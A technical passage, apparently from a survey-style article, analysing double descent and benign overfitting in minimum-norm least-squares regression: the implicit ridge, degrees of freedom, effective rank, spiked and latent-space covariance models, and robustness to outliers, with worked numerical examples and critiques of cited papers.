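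With noise of variance σ² relative to the signal, so that the SNR is 1/σ², the last term of the formula is multiplied by 1 + σ². Xu and colleagues conclude that the error falls strictly from the peak to p = D at any noise level, and ends at

1 − (1 − σ²)n/D.

This is below 1 exactly when the SNR is above 1. Their formulas imply that if the SNR is above 1, the full model has a lower error than every smaller model, for any n/D, and if it is below 1, the best model is the empty one. This rule is simpler than their own description, in which the comparison with the best model below p = n depends on both the noise and n/D, with small noise favouring the larger model.

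However, the low error at p = D does not mean that the model predicts well at new positions. Because the waves are perpendicular, the squared error in the coefficients equals the squared error of the fitted function summed over all D positions, including the n training positions. Xu and colleagues show that, with all waves in the model, the fitted coefficients are the conjugate transpose of the training rows times the training responses. Transforming them back gives a function that equals the observed responses at the training positions and zero everywhere else. Outside the training set, the full model is therefore exactly as good as always predicting zero. Models with p between n and D are worse than that, with or without noise.

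All of the improvement over the null value of 1 therefore comes from positions whose responses are already in the data. In the normal model, a new data point is a fresh draw that almost surely has some component in the span of the training points, so the captured share n/D is a real improvement in predicting new points. The two models nevertheless have the same limit when there is no noise.

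## Correlated features: effective dimension and a formula for the test error

In the models so far, the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the minimum-norm interpolator recovers the same average share, n/p, of the signal's coefficients in every direction. Real features are usually correlated, so the data vary much more in some directions than in others. In a high-variance direction, a small coefficient is enough to change the predictions by a given amount, so the interpolator relies mostly on these directions and recovers a larger share of the signal's coefficients there.

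One formula covers all these cases. It uses the eigenvalues λ_i of the feature covariance, which are the variances of the data along its eigenvectors, and the component β_i of β along the i-th eigenvector. Rotating the features to align with the eigenvectors changes neither the predictions nor the length of any coefficient vector, so we can treat the data as having p uncorrelated features with variances λ_i. Feature i then contributes λ_iβ_i² to the variance of the response.

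### The formula

For p > n, let κ be the positive number that solves

Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) = n.

The left side falls steadily from p to zero as κ grows from zero, so there is exactly one solution. With df2 = Σ λ_i²/(λ_i + κ)²,

test error ≈ [κ² Σ λ_iβ_i²/(λ_i + κ)² + σ²] / (1 − df2/n).

Each ratio w_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ) is the share of the coefficient β_i that the fit recovers on average. It is close to one when λ_i is much larger than κ and close to zero when λ_i is much smaller. The fit misses the remaining κ/(λ_i + κ) of the coefficient, which adds λ_iβ_i²(κ/(λ_i + κ))² to the sum in the numerator. The numerator is therefore the missed signal plus the noise.

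The denominator inflates both. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, explain it through a simpler problem with the same error. In that problem one observes the signal in each direction separately, with some noise, and estimates each coefficient by ridge regression with penalty κ. The noise in each direction has variance E/n, where E is the test error of the original problem. Fitting this noise costs E·df2/n in total, so

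E = σ² + missed signal + (df2/n)·E,

and solving for E gives the formula. Missed signal disturbs the fit just as noise does, which is why the formula inflates it by the same factor. The noise alone adds σ²·df2/(n − df2) to the excess error. The rest of the excess error is the bias.

Suppose that 10 strong directions have variance 1, another 1,000 weak directions have variance 0.001, and there are 100 data points. Then κ is 0.0101. The fit recovers 99% of each strong coefficient and 9% of each weak one, and these shares add up to 100, the number of data points. The strong directions contribute 9.8 to df2 and the weak ones 8.1, so noise adds 17.9/82.1, or 0.22σ², to the error. If the whole signal is in the strong directions, the bias is about 0.01% of the null risk. If the whole signal is in the weak directions, the bias is 101% of the null risk. Predicting zero would be slightly better in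 that case even without noise, because the signal that the fit misses acts like noise and adds error in the strong directions.

As p falls towards n, κ goes to zero, every share goes to one and df2 goes to n. The denominator then approaches zero, so noise produces a peak at p = n whatever the eigenvalues are. The formula also holds for p < n, where κ = 0 and df2 = p, and gives the familiar σ²/(1 − p/n).

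### Why many weak directions act like a ridge penalty

The number κ acts as a ridge penalty, even though the regression has no explicit one. The reason is clearest when the directions fall into a strong group and a large weak group, as in the example.

Let T be the total variance of the weak directions, here 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. In these directions, the data points are nearly perpendicular and each has squared length of about T, as with isotropic data when p is far above n. In the example, the squared length is 1 give or take 0.045, and the inner product of two points is 0 give or take 0.03. So the weak directions can fit any leftover errors e₁, …, e_n with coefficients of squared length about (e₁² + … + e_n²)/T.

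Now let S be the matrix of the strong features and b their coefficients. The strong part of the fit leaves the errors y − Sb, and the weak directions absorb them. The total squared length of the coefficient vector is therefore about

‖b‖² + ‖y − Sb‖²/T.

The minimum-norm interpolator minimizes ‖b‖² + ‖y − Sb‖²/T. Multiplying by T gives ‖y − Sb‖² + T‖b‖², the ridge regression objective with penalty T. The strong coefficients b are therefore approximately those of a ridge regression that ignores the weak directions. The full model still fits the training data exactly, but most of the noise ends up in the weak directions, where it has little effect on new predictions.

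If the k strong directions have variances far above κ and the weak ones have variances far below it, the equation for κ reduces to k + T/κ ≈ n, so κ ≈ T/(n − k). In the example, this gives 0.011, while the exact value is 0.0101. Adding weak directions increases T, which makes the implicit ridge stronger.

In general, no clear line separates strong directions from weak ones, and the equation for κ also covers the directions in between. Bach derives it from a result in random matrix theory. With a ridge penalty τ added to the average squared training error, the sum of μ_j/(μ_j + τ) over the eigenvalues μ_j of the sample covariance is close to the sum of λ_i/(λ_i + κ) over the true eigenvalues, for some κ larger than τ. When p > n, the sample covariance has n non-zero eigenvalues, and each of their terms in the first sum tends to one as τ goes to zero. The second sum must therefore also equal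 n, so κ stays above zero. Bach calls this effect self-induced regularization, as do Misiakiewicz and Montanari.

The same analysis gives a way to estimate κ without knowing the true eigenvalues. The trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, which depends only on the training features, is approximately 1/κ. Noise adds σ² times this trace, or about σ²/κ, to the expected squared length of the fitted coefficients, and the signal adds Σ w_iβ_i².

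### Equal variances again

If every λ_i is one, the equation for κ becomes p/(1 + κ) = n, so κ = γ − 1. Every share is 1/γ and df2 is p/γ² = n/γ. The missed signal is r²(1 − 1/γ)², and dividing by 1 − 1/γ gives a bias of r²(1 − 1/γ). The noise adds σ²(1/γ)/(1 − 1/γ) = σ²/(γ − 1). These are the two terms of the isotropic formula.

For normal features, the exact noise term is σ²n/(p − n − 1), while the general formula gives σ²n/(p − n). With 40 data points and 60 features, the general formula gives 2σ² and the exact value is 2.11σ². With 42 features, it gives 20σ² and the exact value is 40σ², so the formula is unreliable very close to the peak.

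This check also reveals errors in the literature. Hastie and colleagues write the formula in terms of a constant c₀, where κ = 1/(c₀γ). A preprint of their paper omits a factor of c₀ from the variance, which would make the isotropic variance σ²γ and so have it grow with p. The published version includes the factor, but both versions give c₀ in the isotropic case as γ(γ − 1) instead of 1/(γ(γ − 1)).

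### How accurate the formula is

Hastie and colleagues assume that each feature vector is a linear transformation of independent variables with mean zero, variance one and bounded moments of all orders. They also require the eigenvalues of the covariance to lie between fixed positive bounds, and p/n to stay bounded and away from one. With high probability, the bias and variance on a single training set then differ from the formula by at most a constant times n^(−1/7), with an extra factor of ‖β‖² for the bias. This rate is slow, since n^(−1/7) falls to 0.1 only at ten million data points. Hastie and colleagues expect the true rate to be n^(−1/2) and prove that rate for ridge regression with a positive penalty.

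Bach obtains the same expressions under similar conditions, as limits when n and p grow in proportion. His simulations match the formulas even when the eigenvalues follow a power law, a case his assumptions exclude.

Fixed positive bounds on the eigenvalues exclude many interesting cases, which have huge numbers of very weak directions. *Dimension free ridge regression* (Cheng and Montanari, 2022) removes this restriction and allows p to be much larger than n or even infinite. As Misiakiewicz and Montanari state the result, the ridge penalty must be of the same order as the implicit ridge κ, the eigenvalues may not drop too abruptly, and the weak directions may not be too numerous and too equal. The formula's relative error in the variance is then at most (d/n)³/n^0.99, where d is their version of effective dimension. If d is ten times n, this bound falls below 10% only when n exceeds about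 11,000. Misiakiewicz and Montanari add that the result also holds as the penalty goes to zero, possibly with larger errors.

In simulations, the formula is much more accurate than these guarantees require. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) compared it with the average of 100 simulated fits, using 150 data points, about 3,000 normally distributed features, noise variance 0.25 and random coefficients of equal expected size.

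| Eigenvalues | df2/n | Bias | Fitted noise | Excess error, formula | Excess error, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√i | 0.08 | 0.289 | 0.022 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 1/i | 0.22 | 0.015 | 0.069 | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| 1/i^1.5 | 0.38 | 0.001 | 0.153 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 5 large ones, the rest equal | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

When the eigenvalues decay faster, the fit picks up more noise because fewer weak directions are available to absorb it. The bias falls, partly because the weak directions contain less signal for the fit to miss. The simulations stayed within about 4% of the formula for features built from random signs instead of normal variables, and with small ridge penalties added.

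The formula can fail on real data. Imanov and colleagues also computed 3,000 random features of 1,797 images of handwritten digits and trained on 300 of the images. The formula predicts fitted noise of 1.11σ², but the simulations gave 1.27σ². They then multiplied the variance of the 20 strongest directions by 1,000. The formula predicts no change, because the fit had already learned these directions almost completely, but the fitted noise rose to about 3.4σ². They attribute the gap to dependence between the strong and weak coordinates of real images. Uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other, and a formula that uses only the eigenvalues can't account for this.

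### What "effective dimension" can mean

No single number in the formula is the effective dimension, and researchers use the term for quantities that can differ greatly on the same data.

Two of them are the effective ranks, which Bartlett and colleagues use in their theorem on benign overfitting. Both ignore the k strongest directions and measure how many comparable directions remain:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)/λ_{k+1}  and  R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)²/Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

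Both effective ranks equal the number of remaining directions if all the remaining eigenvalues are equal, and both are small if a few eigenvalues dominate. In the example with 10 directions of variance 1 and 1,000 of variance 0.001, r_0 = 11/1 = 11 and R_0 = 121/10.001 = 12.1. After removing the 10 strong directions, r_10 = 1/0.001 = 1,000 and R_10 = 1/0.001 = 1,000. The effective rank of the same data therefore depends on how many strong directions are removed first.

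Noskov, Puchkin and Spokoiny (2025), in *Dimension-free bounds in high-dimensional linear regression via error-in-operator approach*, use the term effective rank for r_0 alone. Their error bounds for a regularized method require, among other things, that n be at least 4r_0², so a low effective rank makes the problem easier in their setting. Misiakiewicz and Montanari define the effective dimension as a number d, at least n, for which Σ_{i≥k} λ_i ≤ d·λ_k at every k up to n. The smallest such d is the maximum of n and r_0, r_1, …, r_{n−1}. In the example with 100 data points it is 1,000, because r_10 = 1,000.

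Bach uses the term for the degrees of freedom, df1 = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) and df2 = Σ λ_i²/(λ_i + κ)². Both are soft counts of the directions with variance above κ, and df2 gives less weight to those below it. The counts depend on κ. In the example, df1 is 6 at κ = 1, 19 at κ = 0.1 and 101 at κ = 0.01. At the implicit ridge, df1 equals n by definition, whatever the data. Only df2 then differs between data sets. (The effective number of parameters of a fitted ridge model is the sample version of df1.)

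The degrees of freedom and the effective ranks are closely related. Suppose that k directions have variances far above κ and the rest have variances far below it. The strong ones contribute about k to df2. The weak ones have shares proportional to their variances that add up to about n − k, so the squares of these shares add up to about (n − k)²/R_k. Hence

df2 ≈ k + (n − k)²/R_k.

In the example, the approximation to df2 is 10 + 8,100/1,000 = 18.1, and the exact value is 17.9. Imanov and colleagues prove a version with constants. If k is the number of eigenvalues of at least κ, and k is at most n/2, then df2/n is at most k/n + 4n/R_k and at least a quarter of k/n + n/(4R_k). Hastie and colleagues give a similar upper bound on the fitted noise. If r_k is at least (1 + c)n for some c > 0, the noise adds at most 2kσ²/n + 4nσ²/(cR_k), up to the n^(−1/7) error. In the example c is 9 and the bound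 is 0.24σ², close to the formula's 0.22σ². The condition on r_k means that the weak directions create a ridge penalty per data point, T/n, larger than the variance of any of them.

For low test error, the effective dimension should therefore be low among the strong directions, with k far below n, and high among the weak ones, with R_k far above n. A single count over all directions cannot capture both. The table compares the example with two other spectra, all with 100 data points. The last column assumes the whole signal lies in the first 10 directions.

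| Spectrum | r_0 | R_0 | r_10 | R_10 | df2 | Fitted noise | Bias, as a share of the null risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of variance 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 990 | 10 | 0.11σ² | 90% |
| 10 of variance 1, 1,000 of variance 0.001 | 11 | 12.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17.9 | 0.22σ² | 0.01% |
| 10 of variance 1, 200 of variance 0.001 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 200 | 200 | 50.5 | 1.02σ² | under 0.01% |

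The last two spectra have nearly the same effective rank r_0, but the fit picks up almost five times as much noise with the one that has fewer weak directions. The isotropic spectrum has the highest effective rank and the least fitted noise, but the fit misses nearly all of the signal. Having many weak directions keeps the noise low, and the bias stays low when a few strong directions contain the signal. "Data of low effective dimension" describes only the second condition.

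### Adding one direction

The formula also shows what happens when the model gains one direction of variance μ, uncorrelated with the others. Suppose n − df2 is large, so that one direction changes κ only slightly.

The new direction takes a share w = μ/(μ + κ). All the shares must still add up to n, so the existing ones must fall by w in total, and κ has to rise to make them fall. When κ rises by a small amount δ, the share of direction i falls by δλ_i/(λ_i + κ)². Setting the total fall equal to w gives

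δ = w / Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ)².

Multiplying the sum in this expression by κ gives df1 − df2 = n − df2, so κ rises by a fraction w/(n − df2) of its value.

The effect on df2 has two parts. The new direction adds w². The existing shares fall, and each w_i² falls by 2w_i times the fall in w_i. Their total fall is w, so these squares lose 2qw, where q is the average of the w_i with weights λ_i/(λ_i + κ)². The net change in df2 is

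w² − 2qw = w(w − 2q).

The fitted noise therefore falls if and only if w < 2q. Since q is positive, this holds for any weak enough direction. If q is at least one half, it holds for every direction.

In the isotropic case q = 1/γ. A new direction with the same variance as the others has w = 1/γ, so it changes df2 by −1/γ², which matches the derivative of df2 = n²/p with respect to p. Up to p = 2n, any new direction lowers the fitted noise. With p = 3n, a new direction lowers it if its variance is less than 4 times that of the existing ones, and with p = 10n if it is less than 2.25 times.

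The next table applies the rule to the example with 10 strong and 1,000 weak directions and 100 data points, where q is 0.091.

| Variance of the new direction | Share w | Rise in κ | Change in df2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.2% | +0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.6% | +0.16 |
| 0.00225 | 0.18 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.1% | −0.008 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01% | −0.002 |

One extra strong direction increases the fitted noise by as much as about a hundred extra weak ones reduce it. A single direction can reduce the fitted noise by at most q², which happens at w = q. A much weaker direction has little effect because it adds little to the implicit ridge.

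Imanov and colleagues derive that raising the variance of a direction i already in the model raises df2 exactly when w_i is above q. This is consistent with the rule for adding a direction. As the variance of a new direction grows from zero, df2 falls until w reaches q, then rises, returning to its original value when w reaches 2q.

They also show that directions with variance far above or far below κ have almost no influence, because changing their variance barely changes their shares. The number of directions with variance near κ matters. For example, with n² directions of variance 1/n², df2/n is 1/n and the fitted noise is negligible for large n. Suppose n of these directions, a fraction 1/n of the total, are raised to variance 1/n, which is close to κ. Each of them then has a share of 0.38, and as n grows, df2/n goes to 0.146 and the fitted noise to 0.17σ². In simulations with 240 data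 points and 57,600 directions, Imanov and colleagues found that df2/n was 0.151, compared with 0.148 from the formula.

A new feature that is correlated with the existing ones changes all the eigenvectors, so the rule does not apply directly. But Imanov and colleagues prove that a rank-k change to the covariance moves df2 by at most 3k, however large the change is. Adding one feature changes the covariance by a matrix of rank at most two, so it moves df2 by at most 6.

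### What the new direction does to the signal

A new direction always raises κ, so the fit recovers a little less of the signal in every existing direction. The missed signal rises by

(2w/(n − df2)) · Σ λ_iβ_i² w_i(1 − w_i)².

The factor w_i(1 − w_i)² is largest at w_i = 1/3, where λ_i is half of κ. A slight increase in κ does little harm in directions with much larger λ_i, because the fit still recovers almost all of the signal there, or in directions with much smaller λ_i, where most of the signal is already lost.

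Against this stands the fall in df2, which reduces the inflation of both the noise and the missed signal. If the new direction contains no signal, the test error falls exactly when

(σ² + missed signal)(2q − w) > 2 Σ λ_iβ_i² w_i(1 − w_i)².

In the isotropic case, when the new direction has the same variance as the others, this condition becomes σ² > r²(1 − 1/γ)². For an SNR above one, this is equivalent to γ < √SNR/(√SNR − 1), and the error of the model with all features included reaches its minimum at this upper bound. If the new direction is extremely weak instead, the condition becomes σ² > 0, so any noise is enough for the new direction to lower the test error, at any γ and any SNR.

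In the example with 10 strong and 1,000 weak directions, suppose each strong direction has a true coefficient of one, so the signal has variance 10. Adding another weak direction without signal lowers the test error if the noise variance σ² is above about 0.02. The added penalty raises the test error overall only if the signal variance is at least about 490 times the noise variance.

Adding a direction that contains signal brings a further gain. While the model leaves the direction out, its whole signal μβ² acts as noise. Once the model includes it, the fit misses only a fraction (1 − w)² of that signal, so the numerator of the formula falls by w(2 − w)μβ². For a new weak direction in the example, this reduction is only 17% of the direction's signal, but the losses in the other directions are of order w/n, so the gain from even a tiny signal outweighs them. With σ² = 0.001, adding a weak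 direction without signal would raise the test error, but adding one that contains more than about a millionth of the total signal variance lowers it.

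## A few strong directions and many weak ones

With correlated features, the minimum-norm interpolator is most likely to predict well when a few strong directions contain the signal and many weak directions absorb the noise. Such data motivate the claim that test error falls steadily only if the effective dimension is low and the ambient dimension is high. In the best-known model of such data, test error does keep falling as parameters are added, and it ends near zero. But this result also depends on how the total variance of the weak directions changes as the model grows, a factor missing from the claim.

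### Three conditions

Dar and colleagues, who updated their 2021 survey in 2026, list three conditions as necessary and sufficient for the minimum-norm interpolator to predict well when the model includes all the relevant features:

- The signal lies in the strong directions.
- The number of strong directions, s, is small compared with n. The survey calls this low effective dimension.
- The number of weak directions, p − s, is large compared with n, and their variance is small but not zero.

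The list appears under the heading "When does double descent occur?", which may be why later papers cite it as a set of conditions for the second descent itself.

The survey illustrates the last two conditions with the spiked covariance model, in which s directions share one large variance and the other p − s share one small variance. In this model, noise adds

σ²(s/n + n/(p − s))

to the error, up to a constant factor. The term s/n is the usual cost of estimating s coefficients from n noisy data points. The term n/(p − s) is the noise that an isotropic fit with p − s features picks up, because the weak directions all have the same variance and absorb the rest of the noise. The approximation df2 ≈ k + (n − k)²/R_k gives the same expression when s is far below n and n is far below p − s. Adding weak directions always lowers this cost, but never below σ²s/n.

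*Overparametrized models* (Montanari, 2025) gives conditions of the same kind for arbitrary eigenvalues. It counts a direction as strong if its variance is at least κ, the implicit ridge. The strong directions must be few compared with n, and the remaining ones must have a high effective rank R_k and contain negligible signal. Since κ depends on all the eigenvalues, a direction that is strong in a small model can stop being strong in a larger one.

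### Features that measure the same hidden variables

Hastie and colleagues study a model in which strong directions arise naturally, the latent-space model. The response depends on d hidden variables, which are uncorrelated and have variance one:

y = θᵀz + ξ,

where z is the vector of hidden variables, θ their coefficients and ξ the response noise. The regression has no access to z. It uses p features, and each feature is a noisy reading of some mixture of the hidden variables:

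x_j = w_jᵀz + u_j.

The vector w_j contains the weights of the mixture, and the reading errors u_j are independent with variance one.

The simplest case has one hidden variable z, a response y = z and features x_j = z + u_j. With one feature, the best prediction is x₁/2, which has an expected squared error of 1/2. With p features, the errors u_j largely cancel in the average, which equals z plus an error of variance 1/p. The best prediction based on this average has an expected squared error of 1/(p + 1).

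Hastie and colleagues assume that the features together measure all d hidden variables equally well, and in their plots the mixtures have variance one on average. The p features then amount to p/d readings of each hidden variable. If θ has length one and there is no response noise, the best linear predictor on the p features has error 1/(1 + p/d). This error, rather than the response noise, serves as σ² in the formula for the test error.

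The hidden variables make all the features vary together, which creates d strong directions with variance 1 + p/d. The other p − d directions contain only reading errors and have variance 1. The coefficients of the best linear predictor lie entirely in the strong directions. The three conditions therefore hold when d is far below n and n is far below p, even though no single feature is strong or weak.

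The table shows the formula's values for 200 data points and 20 hidden variables, without response noise. Always predicting zero gives a test error of 1.

| p | Error of the best linear predictor on p features | Excess error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (best below p = n) | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.331 |
| 400 | 0.048 | 0.057 | 0.104 |
| 2,000 | 0.0099 | 0.0114 | 0.0213 |
| 20,000 | 0.0010 | 0.01065 | 0.0116 |
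| Limit | 0 | 0.01067 | 0.0107 |

Beyond the peak, the test error keeps falling as features are added, approaching its minimum of about 1% of the null risk as the number of features goes to infinity. Hastie and colleagues found the same steady fall with 100, 200 and 400 data points, and the averages of 100 simulated fits matched the formula.

The excess error rises slightly between 20,000 features and the limit, from 0.01065 to 0.01067, but only because the best linear predictor, against which it is measured, improves a little more than the fit does.

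Test error also falls when the response is noisy. With noise of variance 0.1, the best model below p = n has a test error of 0.50. The error is 0.31 at p = 400, 0.14 at p = 2,000 and 0.12 in the limit. No method could get below 0.10, the variance of the noise.

### Why the error keeps falling, and why it stops above zero

In the uncorrelated models, each feature adds an unknown coefficient, so a larger model has to estimate more unknowns from the same n data points. The latent-space model has 20 unknowns at every p, and each new feature is another measurement of the same 20 variables.

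Each new feature raises the variance of the strong directions and adds a weak direction, which raises κ. When p is large, the strong variance is about p/d and κ is about p/(n − d), so their ratio approaches a constant. In the example, κ approaches 11% of the strong variance as p grows, and the fit still recovers 90% of each strong coefficient in the limit. The signal it misses rises from 0.2% of the total at p = 400 to 1% in the limit. Over the same range, df2/n falls from 0.52 to 0.08, so the fit picks up much less noise, and the error of the best linear predictor falls to zero.

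Hastie and colleagues explain the fall by saying that the reading errors are "averaged out", so that the regression approaches one on the hidden variables themselves. That is right, but the regression it approaches is a ridge regression. As before, weak directions with total variance T act like a ridge penalty of T on the strong coefficients. Here T is about p, and the strong features are the hidden variables scaled up by about √(p/d), so the penalty on the coefficients of the hidden variables themselves is d. In the limit the fit therefore minimizes

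Σ(y_i − z_iᵀt)² + d‖t‖²

over coefficient vectors t.

Ordinary least squares on the hidden variables would be exact here, since there are 200 noiseless data points and 20 unknowns. The ridge penalty of 20 makes the coefficients about 10% too small, which accounts for all of the remaining error of 0.0107. More features cannot remove this limiting error, but it falls to about a quarter each time n doubles, from 0.043 with 100 data points to 0.0107 with 200 and 0.0026 with 400.

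The latent-space model also resembles a two-layer neural network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Each feature in such a network is a nonlinear function of a random mixture of inputs, φ(w_jᵀz). It equals a linear function of the mixture plus a remainder uncorrelated with the mixture, and the remainder acts much like a reading error. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for large n and p, noise adds as much error with these features as with normally distributed features of nearly the same covariance. That covariance has the form found in the latent-space model.

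### Ten strong directions

To see what each condition contributes, we can vary the number of weak directions, m, in the earlier example with 100 data points and 10 strong directions of variance 1. The signal has variance 1, spread over the strong directions, and the noise variance σ² is 0.1. Each weak direction has variance 1/m, so the weak variances always sum to 1.

This is close to the latent-space model with its features rescaled. Dividing all features by the same number does not change the predictions of the minimum-norm interpolator. If we divide the features of the latent-space model by √p, then as p grows the strong variances approach 1/d, and the weak ones shrink like 1/p and sum to about 1.

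The first row of the table gives the excess error in this example, and each of the other rows changes one thing. Always predicting zero has an excess error of 1 in every row.

| Data | m = 200 | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 strong directions with the signal, weak variances summing to 1 | 0.102 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| The same, but each weak variance is 0.01 | 0.102 | 0.030 | 0.273 | 1 |
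| The same as the first row, but the signal is in the weak directions | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| The same as the first row, but with 90 strong directions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the error falls steadily towards 0.011, almost all of which comes from fitting noise. The survey's expression for the error from fitting noise gives 0.06, 0.02 and 0.011 at the three values of m, so it is accurate once m is at least ten times n. The error is much larger when there are too few weak directions. It is nine times the limit with 200 weak directions, twice the number of data points, and about 1 with 100, which is no better than predicting zero.

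But a regression on the 10 strong directions alone also has an error of 0.011. Adding weak directions to that model raises the error to a peak at p = 100, and adding thousands more only brings it back to 0.011, so the extra parameters don't help in this example. The latent-space model is different because its strong directions can be found only by combining many features. With fewer than 200 features, its test error never gets below 0.33.

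### When the weak directions have too much variance in total

In the second row, every weak direction has variance 0.01, however many there are. This corresponds to adding irrelevant features, each with this same small variance. The error is lowest, at 0.029, near m = 900, then rises to 0.273 at m = 10,000 and 0.83 at m = 100,000, approaching the error of predicting zero.

At m = 10,000, the fit recovers only 49% of each strong coefficient, even though the three conditions seem to hold comfortably. The signal is in the strong directions, there are 10 of them for 100 data points, and there are 100 times as many weak directions as data points. Each strong direction also has 100 times the variance of a weak one. Recovery is poor because the weak variances sum to 100, which makes κ about 100/90 (the exact equation gives 1.04). The 10 directions have variance 1, which is below κ, so they are no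 longer strong by Montanari's definition.

So a strong direction's variance must be far above the total weak variance divided by n, not just far above the variance of a single weak direction. Dar and colleagues cover this in their list of three conditions by requiring the two groups of eigenvalues to be sufficiently separated. In the latent-space model this requirement is met automatically, because each new feature also adds to the strong variances.

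Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, work out the case of a single strong direction exactly. Let the weak directions have variance 1 and the strong one 1 + g, and let n and p grow with γ = p/n fixed above one. Without noise, a coefficient vector of length one has an excess error of 1 − 1/γ if it lies in the weak directions and

(1 + g)γ(γ − 1)/(γ + g)²

if it lies along the strong one. Moving the signal onto the strong direction therefore lowers the error only if g is above γ(γ − 2). With ten times as many features as data points, g has to be above 80. Li and Sonthalia conclude that alignment between the signal and the strong direction is not always beneficial. They also find that strengthening the strong direction can at first make overfitting "catastrophic", meaning that the excess error grows without bound as γ increases.

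These results depend on keeping the length of the coefficient vector fixed. A coefficient of one produces a signal of variance 1 + g along the strong direction and 1 along a weak direction, so the null risk is larger for the strong direction. Dividing the excess error by the signal variance gives the share of the null risk that remains as error. For the strong direction, this share is γ(γ − 1)/(γ + g)², which is below the share for a weak direction, 1 − 1/γ, for every positive g. At γ = 10 and g = 80, the excess error is 0.9 in both cases, but that is 1.1% of the null risk for the strong direction and 90% for a weak one. When g grows in step with γ, the error becomes infinite only because the null risk does, and it stays near a quarter of the null risk.

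The formula confirms the second row of the table. If g stays fixed while γ grows, the share of the signal that the fit misses goes to one. If g grows in proportion to p, as the strong variances do in the latent-space model, the missed share goes to zero. Li and Sonthalia classify the overfitting in this case as benign.

### Signal in the weak directions

The third row of the table keeps the eigenvalues of the first row and moves the signal to the weak directions. The error still falls after the peak, but only until about 135 weak directions, where it is 0.60. Then it rises, and from about 740 weak directions it is higher than the error of predicting zero.

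The fit can absorb noise harmlessly in the weak directions because it recovers only a small share of each weak coefficient, about 9% at m = 1,000 and 1% at m = 10,000. It also recovers only that small share of any signal in those directions. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026), which also studies interpolators that minimize other norms, describes such a signal as "simply lost".

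The loss is slightly worse than that, because the missed signal also adds error in the strong directions, as noise does. This raises the excess error from 1 to 1.12.

So the eigenvalues that give the smallest error from noise can also give the largest bias, depending on where the signal lies. A measure of effective dimension that uses only the features has the same value for the first and third rows of the table.

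### Too many strong directions

In the last row, 90 of the directions are strong, and a regression on those alone has an excess error of 0.9, by the same formula. The weak directions bring it down to 0.40 because they act as a ridge penalty, but adding more after the first few hundred makes almost no difference. The fit has to estimate 90 coefficients from 100 noisy data points, and the noise in those estimates does not depend on m.

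The error depends on the total weak variance. If the weak variances sum to 10 instead of 1, the limit is 0.23, because a stronger penalty is better when there are so many coefficients to estimate. With 10 strong directions, a sum of 1 is already more than enough.

### Cosine waves and square waves

The simulations by Dar and colleagues with 32 data points and up to 128 features also show how much the benefit of extra parameters depends on the choice of features. The curves discussed earlier use cosine waves as features, added in order of frequency. The first 20 waves have the largest variances, and the noise variance is 0.25.

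When most of the signal lies along those 20 waves, the model already includes it at p = 20, so test error falls steadily beyond p = 32 mainly because the noise spreads over more and more weak directions. With 20 strong directions for 32 data points, the expression for the noise's contribution to test error gives about 0.9σ² at p = 128, most of it from s/n. Test error can therefore fall steadily even when s is not far below n, but it can be small only when s is far below n.

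For comparison, Dar and colleagues used Hadamard features, patterns of +1 and −1, on the same data. Each pattern contains a bit of every cosine wave, so the signal is spread irregularly over all 128 features, and a model with few features leaves out most of it. The left-out signal acts as noise, so the error below p = 32 is high. Past the peak, the error falls far below that of any smaller model. They describe this as a stronger benefit of overparameterization than with the cosine waves.

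But the two curves must end at the same point, because the full sets of 128 cosine waves and 128 Hadamard patterns are two coordinate systems for the same space, and rotating the features does not change the predictions. The Hadamard features seem better suited to large models only because they do worse in small ones.

In the simulation where the best model had fewer than 32 parameters, the signal lay mostly along waves 21 to 38. These waves have low variance, so the condition on the signal fails. The order of the features made matters worse because a model needs at least 38 features to include all of these waves, and by then it is past the interpolation threshold.

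### Outliers in the training data

*Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* tests the minimum-norm interpolator on training data with gross errors. The simulations use 50 training points and up to 5,000 normally distributed features, 20 of which affect the response. In one design, the features are independent with variance one. The other design adds a common component to all the features, which creates one strong direction with variance 1 + p/4, where p is the number of features. Some runs add 100 to 10%, 25% or 50% of the training responses and leave the test data clean.

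With clean training data and an SNR of 2 or 5, the test error is lowest at p = 20. It peaks at p = 50, falls, and then stays nearly constant above that minimum. With outliers in the responses, the test error rises until p = 50 and then keeps falling until p = 5,000, where it is comparable to the error with clean training data. The study concludes that the interpolator is surprisingly robust and predicts better than regression methods designed to resist outliers.

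For the independent design, the isotropic formula suggests that the fit with 5,000 features is robust to outliers only because it barely responds to its training data. With 50 data points, it recovers 1% of the signal, so it predicts almost zero for every new point. If the coefficients are normally distributed, which gives a signal variance of about 20, and the SNR is 5, the test error without outliers is about 6.8 at p = 20 and 23.8 at p = 5,000, compared with 24 for predicting zero. Outliers in 10% of the responses add about 690 to the error at p = 20 but only 10 at p = 5,000. Predicting zero would be even more robust, but the study does not include it among its alternatives.

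For the design with a strong direction, the study reports curves of the same shape as for independent features and concludes that the covariance structure hardly matters. But it finds that, at p = 5,000, errors are considerably higher with outliers than without. The s/n term in the error from noise explains this. The weak directions dilute outliers increasingly as p grows, but the strong direction keeps picking them up at a rate that depends only on n. By the general formula, outliers in 10% of the responses add about 27 to the error at p = 5,000, instead of 10.

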